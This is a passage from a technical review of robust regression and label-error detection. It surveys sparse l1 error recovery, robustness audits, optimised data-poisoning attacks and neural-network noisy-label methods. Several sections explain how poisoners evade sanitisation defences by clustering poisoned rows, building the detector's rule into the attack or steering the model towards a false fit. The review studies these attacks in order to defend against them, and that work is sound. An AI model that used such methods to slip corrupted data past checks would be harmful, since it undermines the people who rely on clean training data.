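| Synthetic | 15 | About 15% |
| YearPredictionMSD | 90 | About 5% |

They give no figure for the temperature data, which have 21 features. The limit drops from the power plant data to the song data by roughly what 1/√p scaling would predict, though the datasets differ in more than their number of features. Exact recovery can still succeed beyond these limits if the errors have random signs, because their leftover pulls partly cancel.

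The next experiment compared two kinds of error on a dataset of 2,000 rows with 15 Gaussian features, in which 200 rows were bad. The first kind had random signs and a size of at least 29σ. Ordinary least squares and least trimmed squares both ranked every bad row above every good one, and l1 recovery and hard thresholding did slightly worse. The success of ordinary least squares suggests the test was too easy. The average leverage was only 0.0075 and the errors' random signs cancelled, so nothing masked the errors.

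In the second version, Zhang and colleagues drew a false coefficient vector β′ with entries between −10 and 10, and made all 200 bad labels follow it. The bad rows then agreed on another hyperplane. Least squares moved about a tenth of the way towards β′, which gave many good rows larger residuals than some bad ones, and its ranking got worse. l1 recovery and least trimmed squares did about equally well, slightly ahead of hard thresholding. (The comparison isn't quite even. For the two least-squares methods, the researchers fitted once and varied the cutoff, while for the others they refitted at each setting.)

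The second adversary coordinates the labels with the features, but doesn't choose which rows to corrupt or what features they have. The experiment also corrupts only 10% of the labels, well below l1 regression's limit of 23.9% for Gaussian features, so no choice of labels could have moved the coefficients arbitrarily far. It shows that l1 regression can resist coordinated labels when the corrupted rows are random, but it doesn't test the attack that broke l1 on the Hawkins-Bradu-Kass data.

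### Choosing λ and buying labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested the procedure that halves λ until the remaining residuals look like noise. They varied the fraction of bad rows from 5% to 40% and the number of rows from 1,000 to 30,000. Over a wide range of settings, the procedure identified exactly the bad rows in all 20 trials. It did better with more rows and fewer bad ones.

Cross-validation, which selected very small values of λ, failed completely at subset recovery but estimated the coefficients well. When few labels were bad, the halving procedure followed by a least-squares refit gave the smallest coefficient error. That error rose as the fraction of bad labels grew, while the cross-validation estimates remained good.

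Trusted labels helped only modestly. In a test with 500 rows, 90 features and 50 bad labels, l1 recovery identified exactly the bad rows in every trial once the smallest of the 50 errors exceeded 2.9, or 29σ. Adding 100 trusted labels lowered this threshold to 2.4. The results were similar for Gaussian features and for the song data. The halving procedure gained little from a trusted set of the same size.

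Zhang and colleagues also compared l1 recovery with a method adapted from a neural network that learns to correct labels. The adapted method gave the most accurate coefficients, especially when there were many trusted rows, but only l1 recovery could identify the outliers.

Zhang and colleagues tested a third, stronger adversary on small samples from a dataset on concrete with seven features. This poisoner knew which rows the expert had already relabelled, and chose both the rows to poison and their false labels. Like the other two, it couldn't change the features. It looked for the direction in which the half-weight condition failed worst. Choosing the trusted rows by integer programming clearly beat choosing those with the highest leverage, or having none. Random choices sometimes worked but did worse overall. Integer programming kept its advantage when the labels were noisy, a case no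 theorem covers.

### Bad features with honest labels

Li, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional outlier detection and variable selection via adaptive weighted mean regression*, generated 100 rows with 400 features, of which only the first three affected the label. They planted bad features in ten rows by adding 12 to each of the first 100 features, without changing the labels. A method based on the mean-shift model missed 98.5% of these rows.

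The three relevant features each have a coefficient of 0.8, so the recorded features predict labels that are 3 × 0.8 × 12 = 28.8 units too high, which is large compared with the noise's standard deviation of 1. But the 97 irrelevant features in the same ten rows are also too large by 12, so a fit can cancel the error by giving a few of them negative coefficients that sum to −2.4. The mean-shift method selected about four irrelevant features on average, which is consistent with this explanation.

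Li and colleagues' own method, which gives each row a weight and uses Huber's loss, found all ten bad rows and flagged almost no good ones. This may be partly due to its starting weights, which come from a separate procedure for detecting groups of influential rows. When only the labels were bad, the method missed 9% of the bad rows and flagged 18% of the good ones.

The weighted method did better here, even though its breakdown point is only 1/n and the mean-shift method's can be as high as one half. A breakdown point measures how robust the estimated coefficients are to outliers, not how accurately a method flags rows.

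### Removing rows to see what changes

In another approach, the robustness audit, an analyst searches for the few rows whose removal would most change a conclusion, usually the sign of one least-squares coefficient. The search ignores whether a row's label looks wrong. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) cite a trial of small loans in which dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

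This approach can catch high-leverage rows that l1 misses. For one feature without an intercept, removing a set S of rows lowers the least-squares slope by exactly

Σ_{i in S} x_i r_i / Σ_{i not in S} x_i².

The poisoned row at x = 20 has a residual of −7.25, smaller in size than those of three clean rows. But removing it shrinks the denominator from 455 to 55. The formula gives the row's effect on the slope as 20 × (−7.25)/55 = −2.64, so removing the row raises the slope from −0.64 to 2.

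The most widely used audit can miss such a row because it approximates this formula. It gives each row an influence score, roughly x_i r_i divided by the sum over all rows, and adds up the scores. Huang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 rows with a slope of about −1, plus one extra row at x = y = 1,000,000 that changed the slope to nearly +1. When set to remove one row, the audit picked an ordinary one, because the distant row had pulled the line so close to itself that its score was almost zero.

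Removing each row in turn and refitting solves this problem but can still miss a group. If the poisoner adds the row at x = 20 twice, removing either copy raises the slope by only 0.17, while removing both raises it by 2.81. Huang and colleagues put ten such rows in a clump beside 1,000 ordinary ones. Adding up the effects of single removals selected a mixture of clumped and ordinary rows. A greedy search, which removes the most influential row, refits and repeats, found exactly the ten clumped rows.

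Greedy search can fail too, since it never puts a row back. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a five-row example in which the most influential single row doesn't belong to the most influential set of three. Their algorithm finds the best set of k rows exactly:

1. Guess the largest possible change η in the slope.
2. Score each row by x_i r_i + ηx_i², and select the k rows with the highest scores.
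3. Calculate the change from removing those rows, use it as the new η, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

In simulations small enough to check every subset, the algorithm always found the best one. It typically needed three rounds, and took less than 0.2 seconds to choose 100,000 rows out of a million. It handles one coefficient at a time. With several features, the analyst first removes the influence of the other features by regression, and the algorithm doesn't redo that regression after dropping rows. A poisoner who distorts it could therefore mislead the search.

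An exact audit can find errors too small for l1 to flag. In the earlier example with 10,000 rows, the poisoner shifted the labels of the 100 rows with the largest |x_i| by 2σ each. A rough calculation from the formula suggests that, of the 100 rows whose removal most reduces the damage, about three-quarters would be poisoned.

The same search on clean data would also return 100 rows, and removing them would move the slope by nearly four standard errors.

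An influential set is therefore not by itself evidence of poisoning. Konrad and Kuschnig note that it may reflect contamination, a wrong model, a distinct subgroup or a real scientific signal. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) derives how much influence the most influential set should have by chance in linear regression, so an analyst can test whether an observed set has more. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) traces the fragility of published results to heavy-tailed labels or correlated rows. In a study of economic growth and night-time lights, the influential rows came from only a few countries and years.

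Other audits provide a guarantee instead of a list. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) computes a number of rows that an analyst could remove, whichever rows they are, without changing the sign of a coefficient. For the night-lights study, which has 209 features, earlier searches had found a set of 2.8% of the rows whose removal would reverse the conclusion, and the paper proves that removing any 0.7% or less could not. If a poisoner had inserted no more than 0.7% of the rows, the clean rows alone would support the same conclusion, even though nobody could say which rows were bad.

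Rubinstein and Hopkins also show that changing only feature values can make a conclusion depend on very few rows in a way that neither the influence-score audit nor an earlier greedy audit detects. Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which greedy search with exact removals failed, but they knew of failures on data built to defeat it, which a poisoner who writes rows can produce.

### What planted errors leave out

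One planted dataset is enough to show that a method can fail, as the Hawkins-Bradu-Kass data do for l1. Success on planted data is harder to generalise, because there are roughly 10²⁸¹ ways to choose 200 bad rows out of 2,000, and a few dozen random draws are unlikely to include the most harmful choices.

Zhang and colleagues also generated the labels from a linear formula, even when the features were real, so every large residual came from noise or a planted error. With real labels, a good row can have a large residual because the linear model is wrong. Real data may also contain errors that nobody planted. She and Owen cite an estimate that routine datasets contain 1–10% outliers. If a method found one of these, the experimenters would count it as a false alarm, because they treat only planted errors as bad.

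In their first recovery tests, Zhang and colleagues set λ with a formula that includes t, the number of bad rows, which an analyst would not know. Nearly all of these experiments also generated the errors by a fixed rule that did not depend on the detection method. A poisoner with a copy of the method could run it on the poisoned data, see which rows it flags, and change those rows until it flags none.

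## Tests with attacks optimised against the defence

Instead of planting errors by a fixed rule, a poisoner can search by computer for the rows that would do the most damage. Security researchers write this search as one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise D(β̂) over the poisoned rows, where β̂ is the model that the learner fits to the clean and poisoned rows together.

D is the damage, usually the model's average error on clean rows that the learner didn't train on. The inner problem is the learner's ordinary fit. In the outer problem, the poisoner may add a limited number of rows, whose features and labels usually have to stay within a permitted range.

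Measuring the damage from a set of poisoned rows requires refitting the model, and the problem of choosing the most damaging rows can have many local maxima even when the fit itself is convex. Researchers therefore start with a set of poisoned rows and improve it in small steps. At each step they calculate how a slight change to a row would move the fitted model, and how that would change the damage. This finds strong attacks but not always the strongest. An experiment can therefore show that a defence fails, but if the defence survives, the search may have missed a stronger attack that would defeat it.

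### Dropping the largest residuals

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, ran the first systematic tests of this kind on linear regression. They predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices, using 1,400 records from each dataset. They scaled every feature and label to between 0 and 1 and kept the poisoned rows in the same range, which ruled out attacks that use a single enormous feature value. Poisoned rows made up 4% to 20% of the training data.

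The attack increased the model's squared error by a factor of up to 156. With 20% poison in the warfarin data, a lasso model's predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients. The poisoner didn't need the training data, since poisoned rows computed on a separate sample usually did about as much harm.

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM, which needs to know the number t of poisoned rows among the n rows:

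1. Fit the model to a random subset of n − t rows.
2. Compute the residuals of all n rows, and keep the n − t rows with the smallest ones.
3. Refit the model to those rows, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling.

TRIM is close to the hard-threshold version of sparse-error recovery, since the rows it drops no longer influence the fit. In effect, it searches for the error vector with at most t nonzero entries that minimises the loss on the other rows, using the fixed count t instead of the threshold λ.

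TRIM has a guarantee that holds however the poisoner chose the poisoned rows. For ordinary least squares, the best possible choice of n − t rows can't have a larger total squared error than the n − t clean rows have under their own best fit. At least n − 2t of the chosen rows are clean, so the average squared error on those clean rows is at most (n − t)/(n − 2t) times the average error of a model trained on clean data. With one poisoned row for every five clean ones, this factor is 1.25.

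The guarantee doesn't cover the other clean rows, of which there may be as many as t. In the movie-ratings example, those could be all the honest ratings of one film. The guarantee also holds only for the best possible choice of rows, which TRIM may not find. For example, TRIM can fail when it has to drop one row from a set made up of the five clean rows on the line y = 2x and the poisoned row at x = 20, y = −20. If the random start leaves out the poisoned row, TRIM finds the right slope. From each of the other five starts, it ends up dropping the clean row at x = 5 and returns a slope of −0.79. Restarting it several times and keeping the fit with the lowest loss would solve this small example.

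In the experiments, ridge and lasso models trained with TRIM had errors within 1% of those of models trained on clean data, even under the strongest attacks. Huber regression, whose coefficients are those of l1 recovery, did much worse. For ridge regression on house prices, the attack multiplied the error by 60, and switching to Huber regression multiplied it by another 3.3. The house-price data are a hard case for methods that rely on residuals, because there are 275 features and only about 470 clean training rows. In an unregularised fit, the average leverage would be around one half, so a row's own label would account for about half of its prediction on average.

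The trimmed-product method of Chen and colleagues, which has a strong guarantee for data with many features, also failed, with an error up to 63,087 times that of the undefended model. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the failure to real data not meeting the method's assumptions about the features.

These tests favoured TRIM because the researchers gave it the exact number of poisoned rows and computed the attack against an undefended model rather than against TRIM. They also measured only the model's error, not how many of the dropped rows were poisoned. TRIM can keep poisoned rows that lie close to the clean ones, so it could produce a good model and still give the movie company the wrong list of hired raters.

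### When the number of bad rows is unknown

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested TRIM without the first of these advantages. They poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses of that rate between 0% and 10%. The model's error rose when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM discarded useful clean rows. Their own version, iTrim, searches for the best guess, and they found it effective against the attacks they tried on 26 datasets.

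Müller and colleagues also tried a simpler attack on the warfarin data, in which the poisoner copies the features of real patients and gives the copies false doses at the opposite end of the permitted range. They added 2% poison, roughly the average share of the data that each of the 59 contributing groups had supplied. The mean absolute error of ridge regression rose from 8.49 to 10.99, and that of the lasso from 8.49 to 11.20. The error of Huber regression rose only from 8.40 to 8.46.

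The contrast with the house-price result fits the theory, because copied features give a poisoned row no more leverage than an honest one, and 2% is far below the share of wrong labels that l1 methods can usually tolerate. Huber's loss works when the poisoner controls a few labels, but it failed when the poisoner could write whole rows and add many of them.

### Rows that look normal to the detector

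In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave the poisoner the harder task of damaging a classifier while getting past five detectors.

| Detector | Rows it removes |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the centre of their class |
| Slab | Those far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
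| SVD | Those far from the few directions that describe most of the data |
| k-NN | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

The loss detector is the closest to l1 recovery, because a row's loss in classification corresponds to its residual in regression. The classifiers were linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a hyperplane. The poisoner knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, and added 3% as many poisoned rows as there were clean ones. Each detector then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, which was more rows in total than the poisoner had added.

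Koh and colleagues ran the detectors one at a time. The last column of this table gives the error under whichever detector worked best against the attack.

| Dataset | Test error without poison | Test error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Little change |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 29.2% |

The attacks defeated the detectors in two ways. The first was to put the poisoned rows close together. A row with several near-copies has close neighbours, so the k-NN detector keeps it. A cluster also pulls the fitted model towards it more strongly than an isolated row does, which lowers the loss of every row in the cluster. In much the same way, each of two copies of a high-leverage row keeps l1 recovery from detecting the other.

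A poisoner loses almost nothing by clustering the poisoned rows. Koh and colleagues prove this for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, as long as the detector's allowed region is convex. If some set of allowed rows would produce a given model, copies of two rows, one from each class, would produce the same model without requiring more rows in total.

The second way was to add the detector's rule to the optimisation problem as a constraint. The L2 and slab detectors depend on the class centres, which 3% poison can barely move, so the poisoner knows in advance which rows will pass. The poisoner then searches for the most harmful of these rows, which the detectors won't remove. The detectors still limit how much harm each row can do. Without the L2 detector's limit on distance, the poisoner could change the model arbitrarily.

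The loss detector is harder for the poisoner to plan for because its output depends on the trained model, which the poisoned rows change. Koh and colleagues therefore had the poisoner first pick a false model that does badly on test data but still fits most of the clean training rows, then search only for poisoned rows that this model would fit well. If the attack succeeds, the trained model ends up close to the false one, so the poisoned rows have low loss. On the spam data, the attack with this step produced an error of at least 23.7% under every detector, while an attack without it reached only 10% under the loss detector.

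This is also how l1 regression fails when a poisoner relabels enough rows to agree with a false model. Any method that looks for badly fitted rows has this weakness if the poisoner can control which model is fitted.

The loss detector did better when the poisoner was wrong about the training method. It greatly reduced the damage when the defender used a different loss function from the one the poisoner expected, or trained with a single pass over the data, while the attacks still worked against the other four detectors. A poisoner who could only change labels also did far less harm, which agrees with the proofs that writing features is much more powerful than changing labels.

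Koh and colleagues suspect that the spam and review data were easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate. They cite earlier work proving that the L2 and slab detectors protect the handwritten digits against any attack that uses only a small amount of poisoned data. A defence that works on one dataset may therefore fail on another.

### Poison inside the noise

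*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against a poisoner that maximises a weighted combination of damage and stealth. The stealth term is greatest when the poisoned rows all lie one standard deviation of the residuals above the clean regression line, or all lie that distance below it. Many honest rows are at least that far from the line.

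The researchers tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which removes rows that influence the model in an unusual way, on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. When the poisoner cared almost only about stealth, most of the defences gave a less accurate model than no defence. Huber regression did poorly at every level of stealth on all the datasets except energy use. Even when the poisoner ignored stealth, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned.

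These results compare each defence with an undefended model. A stealthier attack does less damage to the undefended model, so a defence can perform worse than no defence by removing useful clean rows when there is little damage to repair.

But TRIM can also increase the harm. Suppose the model is a single constant, and 9,000 honest labels scatter around zero with Gaussian noise of size σ. A poisoner adds 1,000 labels of σ. Least squares returns the average, which is off by 0.10σ. Even if TRIM has the correct number of poisoned rows, it removes 1,000 honest rows and no poisoned ones, because about 11% of the honest labels are more than 1.6σ from zero. The fit has already moved up, so TRIM removes more labels from below than from above, which moves the fit further up until it settles at an error of 0.17σ.

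Pure l1 regression returns the median, which is off by 0.14σ. With the classical threshold of 4.3σ, l1 recovery flags almost nothing and gives the same answer as least squares. A threshold low enough to flag the poisoned labels would also flag about 40% of the clean ones.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose another defence, BayesClean, which checks each row against the uncertainty in a Bayesian regression model's predictions. It doesn't require the number of poisoned rows as an input, and it outperformed the earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and poisoned many rows.

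Their poisoner knew the training data and the type of model but not the defence. A poisoner who knew, for example, that the learner used TRIM could target TRIM's weaknesses and should do at least as well. Of these four studies, only Koh and colleagues' built the detectors' rules into the attack.

### The missing test of l1 row-flagging

None of these experiments optimises whole poisoned rows against l1 recovery and then counts how many of those rows l1 recovery flags. In Zhang and colleagues' test on concrete data, the poisoner attacked l1 recovery directly but could only change labels. The attacks by Chen and colleagues targeted feature selection.

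The case against l1 row-flagging under optimised attacks is therefore an inference from related defences. The failures of Huber regression are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because flagged rows still influence the fit, so the coefficients can be poor even when the list of flagged rows is correct. Neither Jagielski and colleagues nor Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report which rows would have been flagged.

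The failure of the loss detector is better evidence. That detector removes suspect rows completely before the final model is trained, so any poisoned rows it found could not have affected the result. The high test errors show that it missed many harmful rows. Those experiments used classifiers, but the detector missed the poisoned rows because the trained model fitted them well, and l1 recovery also leaves a row unflagged when its residual is small.

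The closest attack on l1 selection targets features instead of rows. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, put the lasso in the inner problem. The poisoner tries to make it select or drop chosen features while leaving the other coefficients almost unchanged to avoid notice. Li, Lai and Cui conclude that l1 feature selection is very vulnerable to this attack. By contrast, Maurya and Honorio (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of The Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression*, prove that the lasso can still find the right features when someone perturbs every row, if the perturbations average to zero and meet several other conditions.

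Finding bad rows is also a lasso problem, with the errors γ as its coefficients, so a poisoner could in principle use the method of Li, Lai and Cui to get chosen rows flagged or cleared. But their method limits the total size of the changes, not the number of rows changed. An attack under that limit could alter every label slightly, leaving no sparse error vector for l1 recovery to find.

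## Tests on neural networks with wrong labels

Each label in an image-classification dataset names one class, so it is either right or wrong and cannot be altered slightly. If few labels are wrong, the errors are sparse. The mean-shift model is still difficult to apply, because it needs a fixed feature matrix X and a neural network learns its features during training.

Wang, Sun and Fu (2022), in *Scalable Penalized Regression for Noise Detection in Learning with Noisy Labels*, use those learned features as X. An image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its last-layer features, and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. Here x_i is the feature vector of image i, and y_i is its label written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the labeled class and 0s elsewhere. The equation is still y_i = x_iᵀβ* + γ*_i + noise, but y_i and γ*_i now have one entry per class and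 β* has one column per class.

If someone labels a dog as a cat, the error vector has +1 for cat, −1 for dog and 0 elsewhere. Every wrong label's error vector has length √2, so a poisoner can't hide one by making it small. But correctly labelled rows fit the equation only roughly, because the network uses a nonlinear function, softmax, to turn its class scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that pushes the scores towards one-hot vectors.

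### Flagging half the images

Their method, Scalable Penalized Regression (SPR), starts from the classical leave-one-out test for a single suspect row, which computes

t_i = (y_i − x_iᵀβ̂₋ᵢ) / (σ̂₋ᵢ·√(1 + x_iᵀ(X₋ᵢᵀX₋ᵢ)⁻¹x_i)),

where the subscript −i marks quantities that leave out row i. The numerator is the error in predicting the omitted label, and the denominator is the error one would expect from noise. Giving every row its own γ_i, as She and Owen did, tests all the rows together. SPR repeats the following steps after each pass through the training data:

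1. Collect the current features of all images and compress them, so that there are far fewer features than rows.
2. Split the images into small pieces, each with ten images from each of ten dissimilar classes.
3. In each piece, solve the l1 problem for a falling sequence of λ, and record the largest λ at which each image's γ_i is nonzero.
4. Flag the half of the images with the largest recorded values, and treat the rest as clean in the next pass.

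Splitting the data saves time because the computation needed for the regression grows with the square of the number of rows. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, one pass took about six hours without splitting and 54 seconds with it.

Wang and colleagues prove subset recovery and exact recovery under the same kinds of conditions as Zhang and colleagues, including incoherence and, for exact recovery, a minimum error size. They also assume Gaussian noise. The theorem holds for a suitable λ, but SPR always flags half the data, so its list can be exactly right only if half the labels are wrong.

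SPR always flags half of the training examples, which makes it a poor way to identify the mislabeled ones. In ANIMAL10, a dataset of animal photos with about 8% wrong labels, at least 84% of the images it flagged must have had correct labels. The resulting classifier still reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, SPR kept half of the images, and 93.9% of those had correct labels. It therefore found about 92% of the wrong labels, but about 26% of the images it flagged were correctly labeled. With 80% of the labels flipped, only 30.3% of the kept images had correct labels, while the maximum possible for any method that keeps half was 40%.

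Accuracy can rise without better detection. With 40% of labels flipped, adding SPR to ordinary training raised accuracy from 65.5% to 80.4%. CutMix, a common technique that pastes patches of one image into another and mixes their labels, reached 87.0% without detection. Adding SPR to CutMix raised accuracy only to 89.2%.

### Estimating how many selections are wrong

Wang, Fu and Sun (2023), in *Knockoffs-SPR*, replace the fixed half with a cutoff that depends on the data. They aim to limit the share of wrong labels among the images that the method keeps. (Earlier sections judged the flagged list, but here the guarantee covers the unflagged one.)

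The new method splits each piece in two, cleans one half with SPR, and estimates β on that half. It then tests the images in the other half against that fixed β. An image's γ becomes nonzero exactly when λ falls below the length of its residual, so the test in effect ranks images by how badly a model fitted to other images predicts their labels.

Each image also gets a control label that differs from its given one. For a correctly labelled image, the given label should fit better than the control. For a wrongly labelled image, the method assumes that either label is about equally likely to fit better. The number of images whose control label fits better is therefore an estimate of how many of the others are wrongly labelled. Suppose that among images with residuals below some cutoff, the given label fits better for 1,000 and the control for 40. Then about 40 of the 1,000 given labels, or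 4%, are probably wrong. The method chooses the largest cutoff that keeps this estimated percentage below a limit q.

The proof requires a stricter cutoff than q. With ten classes, for example, the ratio must be below 0.4q. In practice, Wang and colleagues use q itself as the cutoff, starting at 2% and raising it until the method selects some images. If q reaches 50%, the method goes back to keeping half.

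The equal-chance assumption can fail once the network has learned a wrong pattern, because a false label that follows the pattern then fits better than a random control. Wang and colleagues therefore use the network's most confident alternative as the control label. They compared the two choices on CIFAR-10:

| Wrong labels | Control label | Estimated share wrong among kept | Actual share | Test accuracy |
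|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, random | Random | 4.31% | 23.04% | 92.0% |
| 40%, random | Most confident | 5.59% | 1.27% | 94.7% |
| 80%, random | Random | 9.47% | 49.76% | 84.6% |
| 80%, random | Most confident | 19.52% | 26.72% | 84.3% |
| 40%, similar classes | Random | 4.15% | 16.94% | 84.4% |
| 40%, similar classes | Most confident | 4.45% | 2.84% | 93.5% |

With random controls, the estimate was about a quarter of the true share or less. The confident control gave a much better estimate, though it was still too low in the 80% setting. There, the random control let in nearly twice as many wrong labels as the confident control, yet the classifier was just as accurate, so test accuracy is a poor measure of whether a method found the bad rows.

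When 80% of the labels were wrong, 60.47% of the images SPR kept had wrong labels. At least 60% had to be wrong, because SPR keeps half the images and only a fifth of all the images had correct labels. SPR therefore ranked the images almost perfectly, and nearly all the wrong labels it kept were due to its fixed cutoff.

Wang and colleagues also measured incoherence on these data, which requires knowing the true labels. It was low with 40% wrong labels and much higher with 80%, as the theory suggests.

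### Training dynamics in place of a penalty

SPR runs a separate regression on compressed features instead of training the whole network with an l1 loss. A large network can fit every label, including the wrong ones. All the residuals are then zero, so they can't be used to identify the wrong labels.

In *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) give each image an error vector s_i and train it along with the network. They write each entry of s_i as u² − v², start u and v close to zero, and adjust them by gradient descent without an explicit penalty. The method is called sparse over-parameterisation (SOP) because it adds parameters to a network that already has more than it needs.

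The squares produce the sparsity. The gradient with respect to u is proportional to u itself, so each step changes u by a percentage, not by a fixed amount. Suppose u starts at a tiny value a, and the errors learn ρ times as fast as the network. Then u approaches 1 only if the residual, added up over training, reaches

λ = log(1/a)/(2ρ).

If the residual on an image persists, u grows exponentially and absorbs the error in the label. An image whose label the network fits quickly accumulates too little residual for this, so its estimated error stays near zero.

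Liu and colleagues prove a precise version for a linear approximation of the network, in which the predictions are Jθ for a fixed matrix J and weights θ. With very small steps and starting values, the training converges to the solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖² + λ‖s‖₁ subject to y = Jθ + s.

So the l1 penalty reappears, with its strength set by the starting value and the learning rates.

They also prove that this recovers all k errors exactly if k²r < N/(4μ), where N is the number of rows, r is the rank of J, and μ measures how unevenly the rows influence the fit. Equivalently, every row's leverage must be below 1/(4k²). For 50,000 images and a rank of 10, this allows at most 35 wrong labels, even if all rows have equal leverage. The proof also assumes that J has low rank, which prevents the model from fitting arbitrary wrong labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can fit such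 labels.

The experiments went far beyond what the theorem covers. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, SOP raised test accuracy from 82.7% to 90.1%. The network fit about 60% of the training labels, roughly the share that was correct. This suggests that the error vectors accounted for most of the wrong labels, but it's only indirect evidence that they identified the right images. In a separate timing test with half the labels flipped, training with SOP took 1.0 hours, compared with 0.9 hours for an ordinary network.

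### Random flips, similar classes and human mistakes

Most experiments create wrong labels by flipping them either uniformly to any other class or only between similar classes. This table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for SPR and its successor. The 2023 version of SPR uses the same detection idea with the newer training procedure.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | SPR, 2022 | SPR, 2023 | Knockoffs-SPR |
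|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, uniform | 85.7% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 95.4% |
| 40%, uniform | 81.8% | 91.0% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| 60%, uniform | 73.7% | 82.7% | 91.6% | 93.3% |
| 80%, uniform | 42.0% | 64.1% | 80.5% | 84.6% |
| 20%, similar classes | 88.0% | 92.8% | 89.0% | 95.1% |
| 30%, similar classes | 86.4% | 91.3% | 90.3% | 94.5% |
| 40%, similar classes | 84.9% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 93.6% |

The 2023 version of SPR did better with 40% of labels flipped uniformly than with 20%. It flags half the data, so it flags more correctly labeled images when fewer labels are wrong.

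With ordinary training, accuracy was two to three points higher under flips between similar classes than under uniform flips at the same rate. With SPR and its successor, accuracy was slightly lower under flips between similar classes. As training went on with uniform flips, the share of correct labels among the images that the original SPR kept rose steadily. With 40% flips between similar classes, the share rose and then fell, ending at 93.5%, and accuracy fell with it. This was probably because the network gradually learned the wrong pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest stopping the training early.

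Human mistakes are harder to imitate. The CIFAR-N datasets contain new labels that people gave to the CIFAR images. About 40% of the labels are wrong in the "worst" version of CIFAR-10N, which favours incorrect answers where annotators disagreed, and in CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes. Liu and colleagues tested an enhanced method, SOP+, on these labels and on artificial errors:

| Training labels | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, SOP+ | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, SOP+ |
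|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.9% | 96.4% | 76.7% | 78.9% |
| 50% uniform flips | 80.7% | 95.5% | 47.1% | 75.9% |
| 40% flips between chosen pairs | 82.2% | 93.8% | 43.3% | 78.0% |
| Human errors | 77.7% | 93.2% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

On CIFAR-10, SOP+ handled human errors almost as well as artificial ones. On CIFAR-100, it gained 29 to 35 points with artificial errors but only 12 with human ones. The network designs differed between these tests, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, such a large drop suggests that success with random flips does not reliably predict success with real errors in datasets with many similar classes.

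One reason may be that people tend to mislabel images that resemble the wrong class. The features then fit the false label fairly well and leave a smaller residual. Wang and colleagues looked at a random sample of the wrong labels their method had accepted, and most of the images had some feature that could cause confusion between the two classes.

### Where these methods stand

Other methods build on sparse over-parameterisation (SOP). *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) combines it with a method that uses extra information available only during training, and the combination beat either method alone on every dataset tested. *Coordinated Sparse Recovery of Label Noise* (2024) starts from SOP's error vectors.

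Newer methods don't necessarily score higher. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a different kind of method that reached 85.6% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, compared with 93.2% for SOP+ in 2022. The training procedures differ, so we can't tell from these scores which method handles wrong labels better.

Some test sets are also unreliable. On Clothing1M, a million clothing photos with labels taken from the surrounding text on shopping websites, SOP scored 73.5% and the closest competing method scored 73.2%. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) reports that the Clothing1M test set contains wrong labels, so a difference of 0.3 points means little.

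Few studies compare methods by how well they find wrong labels rather than by the accuracy of the final classifier. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) does this by having each method flag a share of the data equal to the true error rate, then counting the wrong labels it missed. No method was best in every test. The most reliable one averages the network's predicted probabilities over all passes of training, then measures how far the average for the most likely other class exceeds the average for the given label. It needs only an ordinary training run, with no l1 penalty. The benchmark excludes methods that require specialised training, including SPR and SOP, so it doesn't show whether either would do better.

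Some methods require the error rate, which analysts rarely know. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested methods that keep the images with the smallest losses and use the known error rate to decide how many to keep. These methods worked well on one set of tissue images at lower error rates. When 90% of the labels were wrong, the network quickly learned the wrong labels too, and the losses on mislabeled images also became small.

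### Features that the poisoner helps to train

All of these experiments used random flips or honest mistakes. A poisoner would look for errors that the network learns easily.

A poisoner who changes only labels can't affect X in linear regression, but can in a neural network, because the labels help to train the features. Suppose a dataset has 20 pictures of a rare dog breed, and the poisoner labels 11 of them as wolves. If the network learns to recognise the breed, the false labels outnumber the nine correct ones, and l1 recovery may flag the correct ones. This works like the movie-ratings attack, except that the network creates the vulnerable direction itself.

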